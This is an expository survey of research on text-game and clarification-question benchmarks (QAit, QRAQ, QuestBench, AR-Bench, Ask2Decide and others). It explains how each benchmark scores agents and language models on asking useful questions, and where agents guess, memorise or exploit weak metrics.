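Côté and colleagues tested two existing agents on newly generated treasure hunts, in which the player must pick up a named object and avoid a decoy. Each agent got one attempt at each game, scoring 1 for the right object, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for running out of time after 1,000 steps. On the easiest level, where the treasure is close by, the agents averaged 0.75 and 0.78. On the hardest, which has 20 rooms and locked doors, both averaged 0.04 and used more than 900 steps per game, usually without picking up either object.

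### Questions about an unfamiliar house

QAit, which Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering*, built on top of TextWorld, combines the question answering of bAbI with the exploring of Home World. The agent starts in a generated house and receives a question. It can then type up to 80 commands before it has to answer. The questions are of three kinds:

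- location, such as "Where is the can of soda?"
- existence, such as "Is there a raw egg in the world?"
- attribute, such as "Is ghargh edible?"

The attribute questions use invented names so that an agent can't rely on having learned that apples are edible. To find out whether a "ghargh" is edible, it has to find the ghargh, take it and try to eat it.

In the easier version, every house has the same six rooms and only the objects change. In the harder one, the map also changes and has between two and twelve rooms. Even with the fixed map, the generator can produce more than 10⁴⁰ different games, so an agent that trains on an unlimited supply will practically never see the same one twice. Yuan and colleagues tested on 500 unseen games for each kind of question and map. Their agents are based on the one in Home World, with a more modern network for reading and a third part that answers the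 question. The table shows the best of three training methods for agents trained on unlimited games.

| Map | Question | People | Random answer | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Location | 100% | 2.7% | 28.0% |
| | Existence | 100% | 49.7% | 69.2% |
| | Attribute | 100% | 49.6% | 51.4% |
| Random | Location | 100% | 3.4% | 25.8% |
| | Existence | 100% | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| | Attribute | 75% | 49.9% | 50.6% |

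The human scores are rough because each is an average over three people, and the researchers had prepared only four games for each kind of question and map. The agents are still far behind, and their scores on location questions are less impressive than the comparison with random answers suggests. The random player picks from all the object names in the game, but with the fixed map the correct answer is always one of the six rooms or the player's inventory. *Policy-based Reinforcement Learning for Generalisation in Interactive Text-based Environments* (Toledo, Buys and Shock, 2023) lists the correct answers in the test set, and 89 of the 500 are "shed". A player that always answered "shed" would get 18% without typing any commands, only ten points less than the best agent.

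Agents that trained on a limited number of games memorised them. After training on a single fixed-map game, one agent correctly answered every attribute question about that game but got 50% on unseen games. Yuan and colleagues also measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether an agent has taken the actions needed to find the answer. This agent scored 0.049 in its training game, so it was answering from memory with almost no investigation. Accuracy on the training game alone would not have shown this.

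### Reading or searching?

QAit prevents agents from memorising whole games, but an agent that fails at it doesn't necessarily fail to understand text. Yuan and colleagues tested this by playing through each game with a fixed procedure guaranteed to find the relevant information, then giving the complete record to an ordinary reading model as a single document. The model correctly answered 86.4% of location questions, 89.9% of existence questions and 93.2% of attribute questions. They describe it as a model that matches words, so the text in QAit is not hard to read, and the agents' difficulty is getting to the right text.

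In *A Sequence Modelling Approach to Question Answering in Text-Based Games*, Furman, Toledo and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer on records of random play and added BERT, a pre-trained language model, to answer the questions. BERT got almost 99% of location questions right when the records contained the answer. On unseen games, the whole system got only 23.2% right with the fixed map and 27.0% with random maps, because it usually hadn't found the object.

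Toledo and colleagues then improved how the agent searched but barely changed how it read. The earlier agents estimated the value of each command and, when tested, always chose the one with the highest estimate. If that command didn't change anything, they could repeat it until time ran out. The new agent learned the probabilities of commands directly and chose at random according to those probabilities, so it could get out of such loops. With unlimited training games and the fixed map, its accuracy rose from 28% to 98% on location questions and from 69.2% to 90.2% on existence questions. With random maps, it reached 73.8% on location questions and 85.8% on existence questions.

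A location score of 98% on games the agent has never played is a strong result that memorised answers can't explain. But it requires little understanding of language. Because every game has the same six rooms, an agent can learn one tour of the house and stop when the name in the question appears on the screen.

Attribute questions can't be answered in this way, and the new agent still did no better than chance on them, scoring 46.2% on the fixed map and 50.2% on random maps. It scored 0.032 and 0.042 on the measure of whether it had taken the actions needed to find the answer. To learn whether something is sharp, a player has to pick it up, find some food and try to cut it. The meaning of a word in the question therefore determines which commands are useful, and none of these agents learned that connection.

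## How do hidden entities make a story a task of asking questions?

The QAit agents could read well enough but seldom reached the text that held the answer. In QRAQ, the agent can always get the missing text by asking a few questions, so it has no house to search, and its problem is choosing what to ask. Guo, Klinger and colleagues (2017) built QRAQ (pronounced "crack") in *Learning to Query, Reason, and Answer Questions on Ambiguous Texts* because people who want help tend to leave details out. A simulated user presents the story and the question, and tells the agent who a variable such as $v stands for when asked. The game ends when the agent answers the question.

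bAbI also has uncertain stories, in task 10, but there "maybe" can be the correct answer. A QRAQ agent can find out.

The variables are hidden entities. Rosenbaum and colleagues compare them to gaps in ordinary text, such as a misspelled name, a description like "Emma's sibling" that the reader can't identify, or the word "somebody".

### Which variables matter

In the standard example of a QRAQ problem, Hannah and Emma start in the office, John in the park, and Bob and George in the square. Six events follow, and the question is where the gift is.

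| Event | Who the variable can be, given the whole story |
|---|---|
| Hannah picks up the gift. | |
| $v goes from the office to the park. | Hannah |
| $w goes from the park to the bank. | Hannah or John |
| $x goes from the office to the square. | Emma |
| Emma goes from the square to the bank. | |
| $y goes from the square to the bank. | Bob or George |

At first, $v could be either of the two women in the office. But in the fifth event Emma leaves the square, so she must have gone there earlier. Only $x has gone there, so $x is Emma, and $v, the other person to leave the office, is Hannah. Both are deducible variables, meaning that their identities follow from the rest of the story.

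Hannah therefore took the gift to the park. Whether it is still there depends on $w, who is either Hannah or John, and no other line helps settle this. So $w is a relevant variable, meaning that the agent may need to know who it is to answer the question. $y is irrelevant because neither Bob nor George ever has the gift. If the question were about Bob, $y would be relevant and $w would not.

A variable can also be an alias, a second label for someone who already has one. If $v is Hannah and $w turns out to be Hannah too, any fact the agent has learned about one also holds for the other.

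Guo and colleagues want an agent to ask only about variables that are relevant and not deducible, and to stop once it can answer. Here the ideal agent asks one question, "Who is $w?" An agent that misses the clue in the fifth event might ask about $v first. It would still reach the right answer, but only after asking the user for something it could have deduced.

### Where is Joe?

A second example needs more than one question. Joe and Bob start in the kitchen and Hannah on the patio. Then $v goes from the kitchen to the garden, $w goes from the garden to the patio, and $x goes from the patio to the basement. Where is Joe?

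The garden is empty at the start, so the only person who can leave it is the one who has just arrived, and $w must be an alias of $v. Four assignments of names fit the story:

| $v | $w | $x | Where Joe is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Bob | Bob | kitchen |
| Bob | Bob | Hannah | kitchen |
| Joe | Joe | Hannah | patio |
| Joe | Joe | Joe | basement |

If the program picks each mover at random from the people in the room, the four are equally likely. An agent that answers "kitchen" without asking anything is then right half the time.

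A query graph shows which questions remain after each reply. At the start, Joe could be in any of three places. If the agent asks about $v and the user replies "Bob", Joe never left the kitchen, and that path ends after one question. If the user replies "Joe", he went to the garden and then the patio, and the agent must ask about $x to learn whether he stayed there. Joe is in the basement if $x is Joe and on the patio if $x is Hannah.

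Query depth is the number of variables that the agent must ask about, in the worst case, to settle the answer. Here it is two, because the longest path has two questions. Starting with $x doesn't lower the depth. If $x is Joe or Bob, one question is enough, but if $x is Hannah, Joe could still be in the kitchen or on the patio, so the agent needs a second question.

### What a question is worth

Guo and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 for a right answer and −5 for a wrong one, and charge it 0.05 for each question. In the Joe story, an agent that asks until it is sure needs one question half the time and two the other half, or 1.5 on average. Its expected reward, compared with that of guessing at once, is:

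> guess "kitchen": ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2  
> ask until sure: 1 − 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.925

Two further strategies show how the scheme treats partial guessing and excessive asking.

| Strategy | Right answers | Questions on average | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess "kitchen" | 50% | 0 | −2 |
| Ask about $v, then guess if unsure | 75% | 1 | −0.55 |
| Ask until sure | 100% | 1.5 | 0.925 |
| Ask about all three variables | 100% | 3 | 0.85 |

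The rewards penalize wrong guesses heavily and needless questions very little. If an agent's best guess is right with probability p, the expected reward for guessing is p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5. When one question would reveal the answer, asking it yields 0.95, so guessing is better only if p is above 119/120, or about 99.2%. In the Joe story, the penalty for a question would have to be 2, forty times its actual value, for guessing to break even. An agent that always asks about everything earns only 0.075 less than the best strategy, so a high average reward does not show that an agent knew which questions to ask.

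These sums are based on the value of information, which is the improvement in expected reward that an answer would bring. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when a language model should ask its user a question. The method compares the expected reward of acting now with the expected reward of asking one question and then acting, minus a penalty for asking.

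The shortcut looks only one question ahead, so it would undervalue the first question about Joe. It would assume that the agent has to guess if the user replies "Joe", and would therefore value asking about $v at −0.55 instead of 0.925. That is still higher than −2, so the agent would ask. It would then compare 0.95 with −2 and ask again. The shortcut could go wrong in stories where two questions are useful together but neither is useful alone.

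A common alternative is to ask whichever question removes the most uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this can favour questions that are irrelevant to the task. In the gift story, $w and $y each have two candidates, so asking about either removes the same amount of uncertainty about the story, but only $w affects where the gift is.

They also consider users who can correct an assistant after it has acted. When corrections took little effort, asking a question often had no advantage, by their method's estimate, over answering and being corrected. In QRAQ the first answer is final, which is a large part of why asking helps so much.

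### What the designers can set

Guo and colleagues made four types of problem and scaled the difficulty of each by setting the number of variables, the query depth and the length of the story, and by adding aliases and paraphrases. They can change most of these without changing the others. If the question in the second example were about Hannah instead of Joe, the story would have the same three variables but a depth of one, because only $x could be Hannah. Adding events with named people in other rooms would make the original story longer but keep the depth at two. Paraphrases change the wording but not the logic, so they test reading more than planning.

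More variables can also make the order of the questions matter. Suppose that a fourth person, Emma, is in the garden from the start and could be $w. An agent that asks about the variables in story order may need three questions. An agent that starts with $w, in the middle of the chain, never needs more than two. If $w is Joe, it only has to ask about $x, and if $w is Emma, it only has to ask about $v. If $w is Bob, it needs no more questions, because Joe is in the kitchen. Both orders take 1.75 questions on average, so both would earn the same average reward.

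The main benefit of generating the stories is that the simulator can determine exactly what information is missing. It can list every assignment of names that fits the text, work out the answer under each one, and rule out any that a reply contradicts. If all the remaining assignments give the same answer, the agent doesn't need to ask anything else. If they give different answers, any answer from the agent is a guess, even if it is correct. In the Joe story, two assignments remain after the user says that $v is Bob. Joe is in the kitchen under both, so the agent should stop asking, even though $x is still unidentified. In e-QRAQ, the extended version, the simulated user tells the agent when a correct answer was a guess.

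In ordinary conversations, someone has to judge afterwards which questions were necessary, and people may disagree. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in a realistic setting by recording in advance where each missing detail can be found. It gives AI agents 130 incomplete requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone, along with a history of 3,051 things the phone's owner had done. If the owner asks the agent to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow, the history shows which restaurant that is, but only the owner can supply the time and the number of guests. The restaurant corresponds to a deducible variable in QRAQ, and the time and number of guests correspond to relevant variables that the agent has to ask about.

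Claude Opus 5 asked for 44% of the details that only the user knew, the highest share among the seven models that Ning and colleagues tested. Between 60% and 77% of the models' questions were first requests for such a detail, and the rest were irrelevant, repeated or answerable from the history. Some of the correct decisions also look like luck. Kimi K3 asked for only 16% of the details known only to the user but got 39% of the decisions that depended on them right. The gap is approximate because the two figures are different kinds of averages, but it is still large given that the designers tried to choose values that differed from the apps' defaults.

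### Earlier learners that could ask

Before QRAQ, *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016), from Facebook AI Research, let learning systems talk with a teacher. It used bAbI's easiest task and questions about films, and varied what happens after the learner answers. In some of the ten versions, the teacher only says whether the answer is right. In others, the teacher gives the correct answer, points to the fact that answers the question, or gives a hint, such as that the people in the story are "downstairs". In two versions, the learner says "Can you help me?" after a mistake and receives either the right answer or a relevant fact.

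Asking for help here is very different from asking in QRAQ, because the story is complete, so the learner could have answered without help, and the request comes after the mistake. Weston also generated the conversations in advance, with answers that were right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time, so the learner didn't decide whether to ask. Weston was studying the feedback. A network that learned to predict the teacher's next remark could learn to answer questions without any reward, presumably because predicting "Yes, that's right!" requires knowing which answer is right.

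In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) let the learner ask a question before answering. The learner, called the student, answers questions about films using a list of facts, and nine tasks make this difficult in different ways. The teacher may misspell the question ("Which movvie did Tom Hanks sttar in?"), the student may have trouble finding the relevant fact, or the fact may be missing from its list.

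The table shows the accuracy of students that never asked questions and students that always asked them, in both training and testing. Each figure is the best of ten runs.

| Obstacle | Never asks | Always asks |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled question, teacher rephrases it | 75.4% | 88.9% |
| Correct answer missing from the student's facts | under 1% | 88.5% |
| One fact missing, with human teachers | 30.8% | 79.7% |

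When facts were missing, the student asked, "I don't know. What's the answer?" The teacher gave the answer, talked about something else for a while, and then asked the original question again. The second and third rows therefore mostly measure whether the student could remember and use the answer. Students could also become dependent on help. On the misspelled questions, a student that had trained with help but could not ask for it in the test scored 64.0%, lower than one that had never had help.

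In another experiment the student decided for itself whether to ask. It received 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and paid a cost between 0 and 2 for asking. If a student would be right with probability p unaided, and always right after asking, then asking raises its expected reward by

> 1 − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − p)

before the cost. A student that is bound to fail on its own should pay anything up to 2, the top of the range, and one that is already certain should pay nothing. The trained students behaved roughly like this. Well-informed ones stopped asking while the cost was still low, and poorly informed ones went on longer.

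The student still decided only whether to ask and what to answer. It could ask at most once, and the task fixed the type of question. A QRAQ agent can ask several times and must choose which variable to ask about. The reply is only a name, so learning that $v is Joe doesn't help an agent that can't track Joe from room to room.

### A truthful user and visible gaps

The simulated user in QRAQ always tells the truth, so the benchmark never tests whether an agent notices when answers conflict, although people do misremember and contradict themselves. If the user said that $v is Joe and then that $x is Bob, the answers couldn't both be right, because if Joe was the one who left the kitchen, Bob is still in it. An agent that tracked the story would notice the conflict and might ask again.

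*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates six kinds of user. One gives precise replies, and the others are vague, wander off the subject, contradict themselves, get facts wrong or refuse to answer. Across 6,120 conversations, ten language models tended to answer too early, and they did worse as the conversations got longer.

QRAQ also marks each piece of missing information with a dollar sign, so the agent has to judge only whether the gap matters. Ordinary requests don't mark what is missing. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, language models seldom asked for clarification of ambiguous questions, which had about 4.3 possible readings each. Thinking for longer may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models requested fewer clarifications as they put in more effort.

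Those questions also differ from QRAQ's in a way that Li, Kim and Wang (2025) make precise in *QuestBench*. An ambiguous request has several readings, each of which can be answered. An underspecified one has a single reading but lacks a value needed for the answer, as when a problem says that Janet eats one of her eggs but not how many she started with. QRAQ stories are underspecified. QuestBench uses logic, planning and arithmetic problems that can be solved once one missing value is known, and the model picks a question from a list. The best language models of early 2025 chose correctly more than 80% of the time in arithmetic but less than half the time in logic and planning. They sometimes chose wrongly even on problems they could solve when nothing was missing. Those models are old now, but the result supports QRAQ's premise that finding the right question is a separate skill from solving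 the completed problem.

A QRAQ agent can ask only one form of question, "Who is $v?" A person would more naturally ask "Did Joe leave the kitchen?", which would distinguish the same cases without mentioning a variable. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model ask in its own words. Each problem has a hidden intended meaning and a list of the details that separate it from the alternatives, such as whether a contestant is male or female. A program matches each question to one of these details or marks it as unsupported. The model scores 1 for finding the intended meaning, with deductions for the length of its messages and for unhelpful questions. Its regret is the difference between its total and that of a reference planner working from the same list. The program can match a question wrongly, and a sensible question about a detail missing from the list would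 count against the model. In QRAQ the agent names the variable it wants, so the simulator never has to interpret the question.

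## Does a correct answer show that the right questions were asked?

The QRAQ simulator can work out which variables matter in every story, so Guo and colleagues could score an agent's questions separately from its answers. They used four measures, in which a trajectory is everything the agent does in one problem, from its first question to its answer:

- Answer accuracy is the share of problems with a correct final answer, however the agent reached it.
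- Trajectory accuracy is the share in which the agent asked only about relevant variables and then answered correctly.
- Trajectory completeness is the share in which it asked about all the relevant variables and no others, and then answered correctly.
- Query accuracy is the share of its questions, over all problems, that were about relevant variables.

The measures come apart on an invented story like this one:

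> Mary and John are in the kitchen. Sandra is in the garden. Daniel and Emma are in the office.  
> $v goes from the kitchen to the garden.  
> $w goes from the garden to the hall.  
> $x goes from the office to the bathroom.  
> Where is Mary?

Mary may have stayed in the kitchen, walked to the garden, or gone on to the hall. $v and $w are relevant, but $x is not, because Mary was never in the office. Suppose $v is Mary and $w is Sandra, which puts Mary in the garden, and four agents all answer "garden". The last column uses QRAQ's rewards, 1 for a right answer minus 0.05 for each question the agent asks.

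| Questions asked first | Right answer | Only relevant questions | Complete | Relevant questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v, $w | yes | yes | yes | 2 of 2 | 0.90 |
| $v | yes | yes | no | 1 of 1 | 0.95 |
| $x, $v, $w | yes | no | no | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |
| $x | yes | no | no | 0 of 1 | 0.95 |

Answer accuracy over these four episodes is 100%, trajectory accuracy is 50%, trajectory completeness is 25%, and query accuracy is 5 out of 7, or 71%. The two agents that guessed earned more reward than the two that made sure, though over many stories the penalties for wrong guesses would far outweigh this advantage.

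### What the QRAQ agents had learned

Guo and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 problems for each data set. The agents were memory networks, the kind of model that had done well on bAbI. Some learned only from the rewards, while others had supervised training, which supplied the right question at every turn.

On stories of 15 to 20 sentences, an improved version of the reward-trained agent answered 89.0% of the problems correctly, but only 32.1% of its questions were relevant and 46.9% of its episodes were complete. So in nearly half of the problems it got right, it had asked a needless question or left out a necessary one.

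The gap between the two kinds of training was largest on the problems with the greatest query depth:

| Agent | Answer accuracy | Trajectory completeness | Share of right answers from incomplete episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rewards | 64.2% | 37.8% | 41% |
| Told the right question | 91.4% | 80.9% | 11% |

The supervised agent's results show that a memory network can learn to ask well from this much data. The reward-trained agent had a strong incentive to do the same, because an agent that is right 64.2% of the time and wrong otherwise loses about 1.15 points per problem, even before deductions for its questions. It probably struggled because the large reward or penalty comes at the end of an episode and does not show which of several questions helped. The supervised agent received that information at every turn, much as the early memory networks for bAbI received the supporting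 facts.

Guo and colleagues took it as a sign of guessing that the reward-trained agent's query accuracy followed the proportion of variables that were relevant. An agent that picks variables at random would produce the same pattern. Its first question would be relevant 20% of the time in a story where one of five variables is relevant, and 80% of the time in a story where four of five are. An agent that could tell which variables matter should score high on both stories.

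An agent that asks questions at random can still get every answer right. If one variable in five is relevant and the agent asks about them in random order until it finds the one it needs, it asks three questions on average. A third of its questions are then relevant and only one episode in five is complete, but every answer is correct. The 32.1% query accuracy on the long stories is close to the third expected from such a search. The 46.9% completeness is much higher than one in five, so either many of those stories had fewer variables or the agent did better than chance on some of them.

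### A simulated user that explains

Rosenbaum and colleagues extended the simulator so that it comments on each of the agent's actions. In one example, Paul and Charles start in the attic, $V4 leaves the attic for the porch, and the question is where Charles is. The agent asks about $V1, and the simulated user replies that the question did not help because $V1 does not appear in the problem. The agent then correctly answers "porch", but the simulated user calls this a guess, since Charles could equally have been in the attic.

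After a useful question, the comment states what can be inferred from the reply, for example that $V0 is Silvia and so Maria cannot be in the boudoir. At each turn the simulator can also list the answers that are still possible and the variables that are still relevant. Rosenbaum and colleagues trained an end-to-end memory network to choose its next step and produce one of these two lists at the same time.

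The network was right more than 90% of the time when it answered, but only about 50% of the time when it asked. Its explanations showed a similar gap, scoring 0.9 for possible answers and 0.09 for relevant variables on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that are listed. Learning to list the possible answers did not affect its choices, but learning to list the relevant variables slowed its training by a factor of about four.

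In principle, the possible answers and the relevant variables can be listed from the same knowledge, because a variable is relevant when learning who it is could rule out an answer. A network that had worked through the possibilities should therefore have been able to produce both lists. The network tested may have found the possible answers by a cruder method, such as listing the room where the person started and any room that a variable entered from there. Rosenbaum and colleagues did not tune the network, though more than five runs gave nearly the same results. The number of relevant variables in a typical story also affects how bad 50% is, as with query accuracy in QRAQ.

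### Choosing a question from a list

In QuestBench, a language model picks a question that would supply one missing fact. Li and colleagues score only this choice. The model never has to use the reply, so it cannot get credit for a lucky answer.

The logic problems are about a person called Alice. The model reads rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", along with a few facts about her, and has to say what it would need to know to decide whether she is, for instance, pleasant. To choose which fact to leave out, a program searches backwards from "Alice is pleasant" and from "Alice is not pleasant" to find the facts that would prove each. It then withholds a fact on which the two proofs differ, and checks that the rest of the text leaves the question open. The planning problems are about stacks of blocks. The model sees only part of the starting position and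 picks the observation it needs to find the shortest plan. In some of these problems the right choice is "No questions needed", so a model that always asks gets them wrong.

A logic problem offers 38 choices on average, and random picking takes about six tries to hit a correct one, so luck plays a small part. The best model on logic, OpenAI's o1-preview, chose correctly 49.9% of the time. The best on planning, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 47.3%. A simple program that searches outward through the rules got 80.6% on the logic problems when it searched five steps deep and 99.8% at ten steps. The task therefore requires little beyond systematic search, which these models evidently did not carry out.

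When Li and colleagues kept only the problems that GPT-4o could solve when given the missing fact, its planning score rose from 24.5% to 33.4%, but its logic score stayed at 27.4%. Being unable to solve the completed problem therefore explains some of its planning errors but none of its logic errors.

### When several facts are missing

Each QuestBench problem is missing one fact and needs only one question, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model stops asking at the right time. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends QuestBench to problems with up to four missing facts. Its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, also includes school mathematics, gene regulation, medical guidelines and the game Twenty Questions. The paper measures difficulty by k, the smallest number of facts that is certain to settle the answer. This measure is close to QRAQ's query depth.

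A model can give the correct answer without asking the right questions. In MediQ, an older benchmark in which a model questions a patient, a model with 30 billion parameters chose the correct answer in roughly 60% to 70% of cases from the opening information alone. Huang and colleagues therefore test each problem with every possible hidden answer. If a model knows only that an animal can swim and that it may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, always answering "dolphin" will be right in one version and wrong in the other three.

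They score both the answer and what they call final sufficiency, which is whether the facts the model collected leave only one possible answer. The e-QRAQ simulator uses the same check to label a correct answer a guess. Final sufficiency is more lenient than trajectory completeness, because a model can ask unnecessary questions and still pass as long as it also asks the necessary ones.

The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always noticed that something was missing in the logic problems, but they underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model correctly named the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or 20% when three were. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. The same models answered correctly when given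 all the missing facts, so they failed because they had not asked for them.

For 12 of 14 models, episodes that began with an irrelevant question and continued with a relevant one ended with sufficient information within five percentage points as often as those that began well. Models that asked more questions also tended to do better, and the correlation between number of questions and performance rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 with three. QRAQ's trajectory accuracy counts an episode as failed after a single irrelevant question, so it would not distinguish a model that recovers from one that stops asking early.

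The order of the questions also mattered in the medical problems. An early finding, such as whether a pain is acute or chronic, determines which examination should come next. Models that collected every necessary fact but in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers than those that followed the guideline. Huang and colleagues observed this in the models' own conversations and did not shuffle the order, so the explanation may be that a model which understands the guideline both asks in the right order and reads the replies correctly.

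### Open conversations

*From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces AR-Bench, which lets a model ask questions in its own words for up to 25 rounds. It has three kinds of puzzle. In the detective cases, the model questions five suspects, some of whom mislead it, and names the murderer. In the situation puzzles, it asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange event, such as a letter dated a week after its writer's funeral. In the number game, it guesses a four-digit number and learns how many digits are right and in the right place.

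AR-Bench's designers control what information is missing from each story puzzle by writing a list of key questions that together cover the whole solution. Another language model judges how many of these the conversation has settled, so AR-Bench scores the questions a model asks as well as its answer. GPT-4o settled 51.2% of the key questions in the detective cases and 44.0% in the situation puzzles, and it found the number in 35% of number games. Undergraduates did far better on the same tasks. Allowing Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters 100 rounds instead of 25 raised its score in the number game only from 8% to 18%, and barely helped in the other two tasks.

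The number game's score for individual guesses is a poor measure of how useful each guess is as a question, because it rises only as the guess gets closer to the secret number. If none of a guess's four digits is in the secret number, the guess scores zero, even though it cuts the 5,040 possible numbers to the 360 that use only the other six digits.

Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), in *BALAR*, found a flaw in the score for the situation puzzles too. The score compares the letters in the model's explanation with those in the correct one and ignores their order, so the right letters in any order would get full marks. They judged the meaning of the explanation instead.

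BALAR is a method for choosing questions, which a program runs around an unmodified language model. The model first lists a few features that could distinguish the possible answers, such as whether a patient's headaches are acute, chronic or episodic. It labels each value as likely, neutral or unlikely, drafts questions, and labels how likely each reply would be under each value. The program turns the labels into probabilities and asks the question with the largest

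> expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the reply

It then updates the probabilities after each reply and adds new features when the old questions can no longer narrow things down.

On AR-Bench and on a set of 140 multiple-choice patient cases, with at most ten questions each, two open models from the Qwen family scored as follows:

| Task | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | QwQ, 32 billion parameters, trained to reason |
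|---|---|---|
| Detective cases | 46% | 51% |
| Situation puzzles | 52% | 71% |
| Patient cases | 71.4% | 70.0% |

These scores are for final answers only, and both models are far behind the leading ones of late 2026. But Echarghaoui and colleagues also isolated the effect of the questions. On the patient cases, they kept the Qwen2.5 model and the rest of the method the same and changed only how the program picked from its list of questions. Picking by expected gain gave 67.9% correct answers, letting the language model pick gave 61.4%, and picking at random gave 52.1%. Better questions led to better answers, although random ones were enough in about half of the cases.

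Another of their experiments shows that much of the score on these cases does not depend on the questions. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, ask 25 questions per patient, and a larger model chose the answer from the conversation. The small model mostly repeated itself, typically asking only two or three different questions, but the larger model was still right in 67.5% of cases. After they trained the small model on conversations conducted by BALAR and rewarded it for reducing uncertainty, it asked roughly seven different questions and the score rose to 75.6%.

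### Asking well and answering badly

Guessing helps much less when the answer is an exact number. In *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026), a program generates a math problem with a single correct answer, then withholds one fact needed to solve it, such as the resistance of one resistor in a circuit. The model being tested has to request that fact in its own words. A second language model, which is given only the missing fact, supplies it if the request matches and declines otherwise, including when the request is just for general help.

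Al Bateh and Saab sort the 2,310 problems into three outcomes. The table shows the results without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Never got the fact | Got the fact, wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 18.7% | 7.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 68.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 23.1% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 38.5% | 49.0% |

Each row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, so practically no model answered correctly without the missing fact. A correct answer in this benchmark is therefore evidence of a good question, though we can infer little from an incorrect one about how well the model asked. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained the fact more often than any other model in the table but had the lowest answer score. Some failures in the first column may also be due to the second language model, GPT-4o mini, which is old and small and could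 have rejected a valid request.

A sensible question may get no useful answer if the person replying has a goal in mind but not every detail. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tests models that may ask about a vague search request before they carry it out. The simulated user replies "unknown" if the hidden description of what it wants doesn't cover the question. When models could ask one question, 60% to 70% of the replies were "unknown", depending on the model. QRAQ has no such replies, because every variable has a value and the user always gives it.

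### Facts that only sound important

A model that asks about everything will usually find what it needs, so a test of asking also has to include things that are not worth asking about. QRAQ includes irrelevant variables, but their number varies from story to story, and so does the score a model would get by asking about everything. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving many of its relevant facts a twin, a fact of the same form that makes no difference. An agent that asks indiscriminately should uncover relevant facts and their twins at about the same rate.

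The Ask2Decide benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and some incomplete records, and a simulated operator has the missing facts. In one task, vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00, which changes the best route. A paired fact, that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

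An optimisation program works out how much each fact matters. For a fact h, it calculates

> regret(h) = the loss of the safest plan, in the worse of two cases: h holds, or h does not hold

If a single plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero and the question is not worth asking. This can hold even when the fact has large consequences. In a task about blending sweets, a rise in the price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so an agent loses nothing by not knowing about the rise. QRAQ's relevant variables are similarly the ones that can change the answer.

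Tang and colleagues tested four recent models. They scored each agent's first plan from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (a plan that nobody could carry out) and compared it with the plan the same model made when given all the facts at the start. An agent could revise a rejected first plan twice.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss, first plan | Loss, told everything | Loss, last plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
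| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had the facts, but when it had to ask for them, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked. Before their first plan, the other three uncovered between 39% and 52% of the relevant facts and between 32% and 41% of their irrelevant twins. They preferred the facts that mattered by only 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the count includes facts that the operator volunteered. The preference disappeared on the largest group of tasks, which had many flights, ships or clients to keep track of. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

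Most of these differences do not show in the last column. Three of the models began far apart and ended within 0.03 of each other, because an agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong and often which part of the plan to fix. GLM-5.3 Flash cut its loss by more than a third this way while asking almost no questions. Tang and colleagues therefore judge asking by the first plan and treat the last plan as a measure of recovery.

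How much a rejection reveals also depends on who plays the operator. In 79 sessions with 19 people as operators, 43% of replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary language model in that role left it out only 7% of the time, so the agent could often repair its plan without asking. After Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated operator to behave more like the people, it left out the fact in 48% of such replies.

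## How do current language models score on story tasks and text games?

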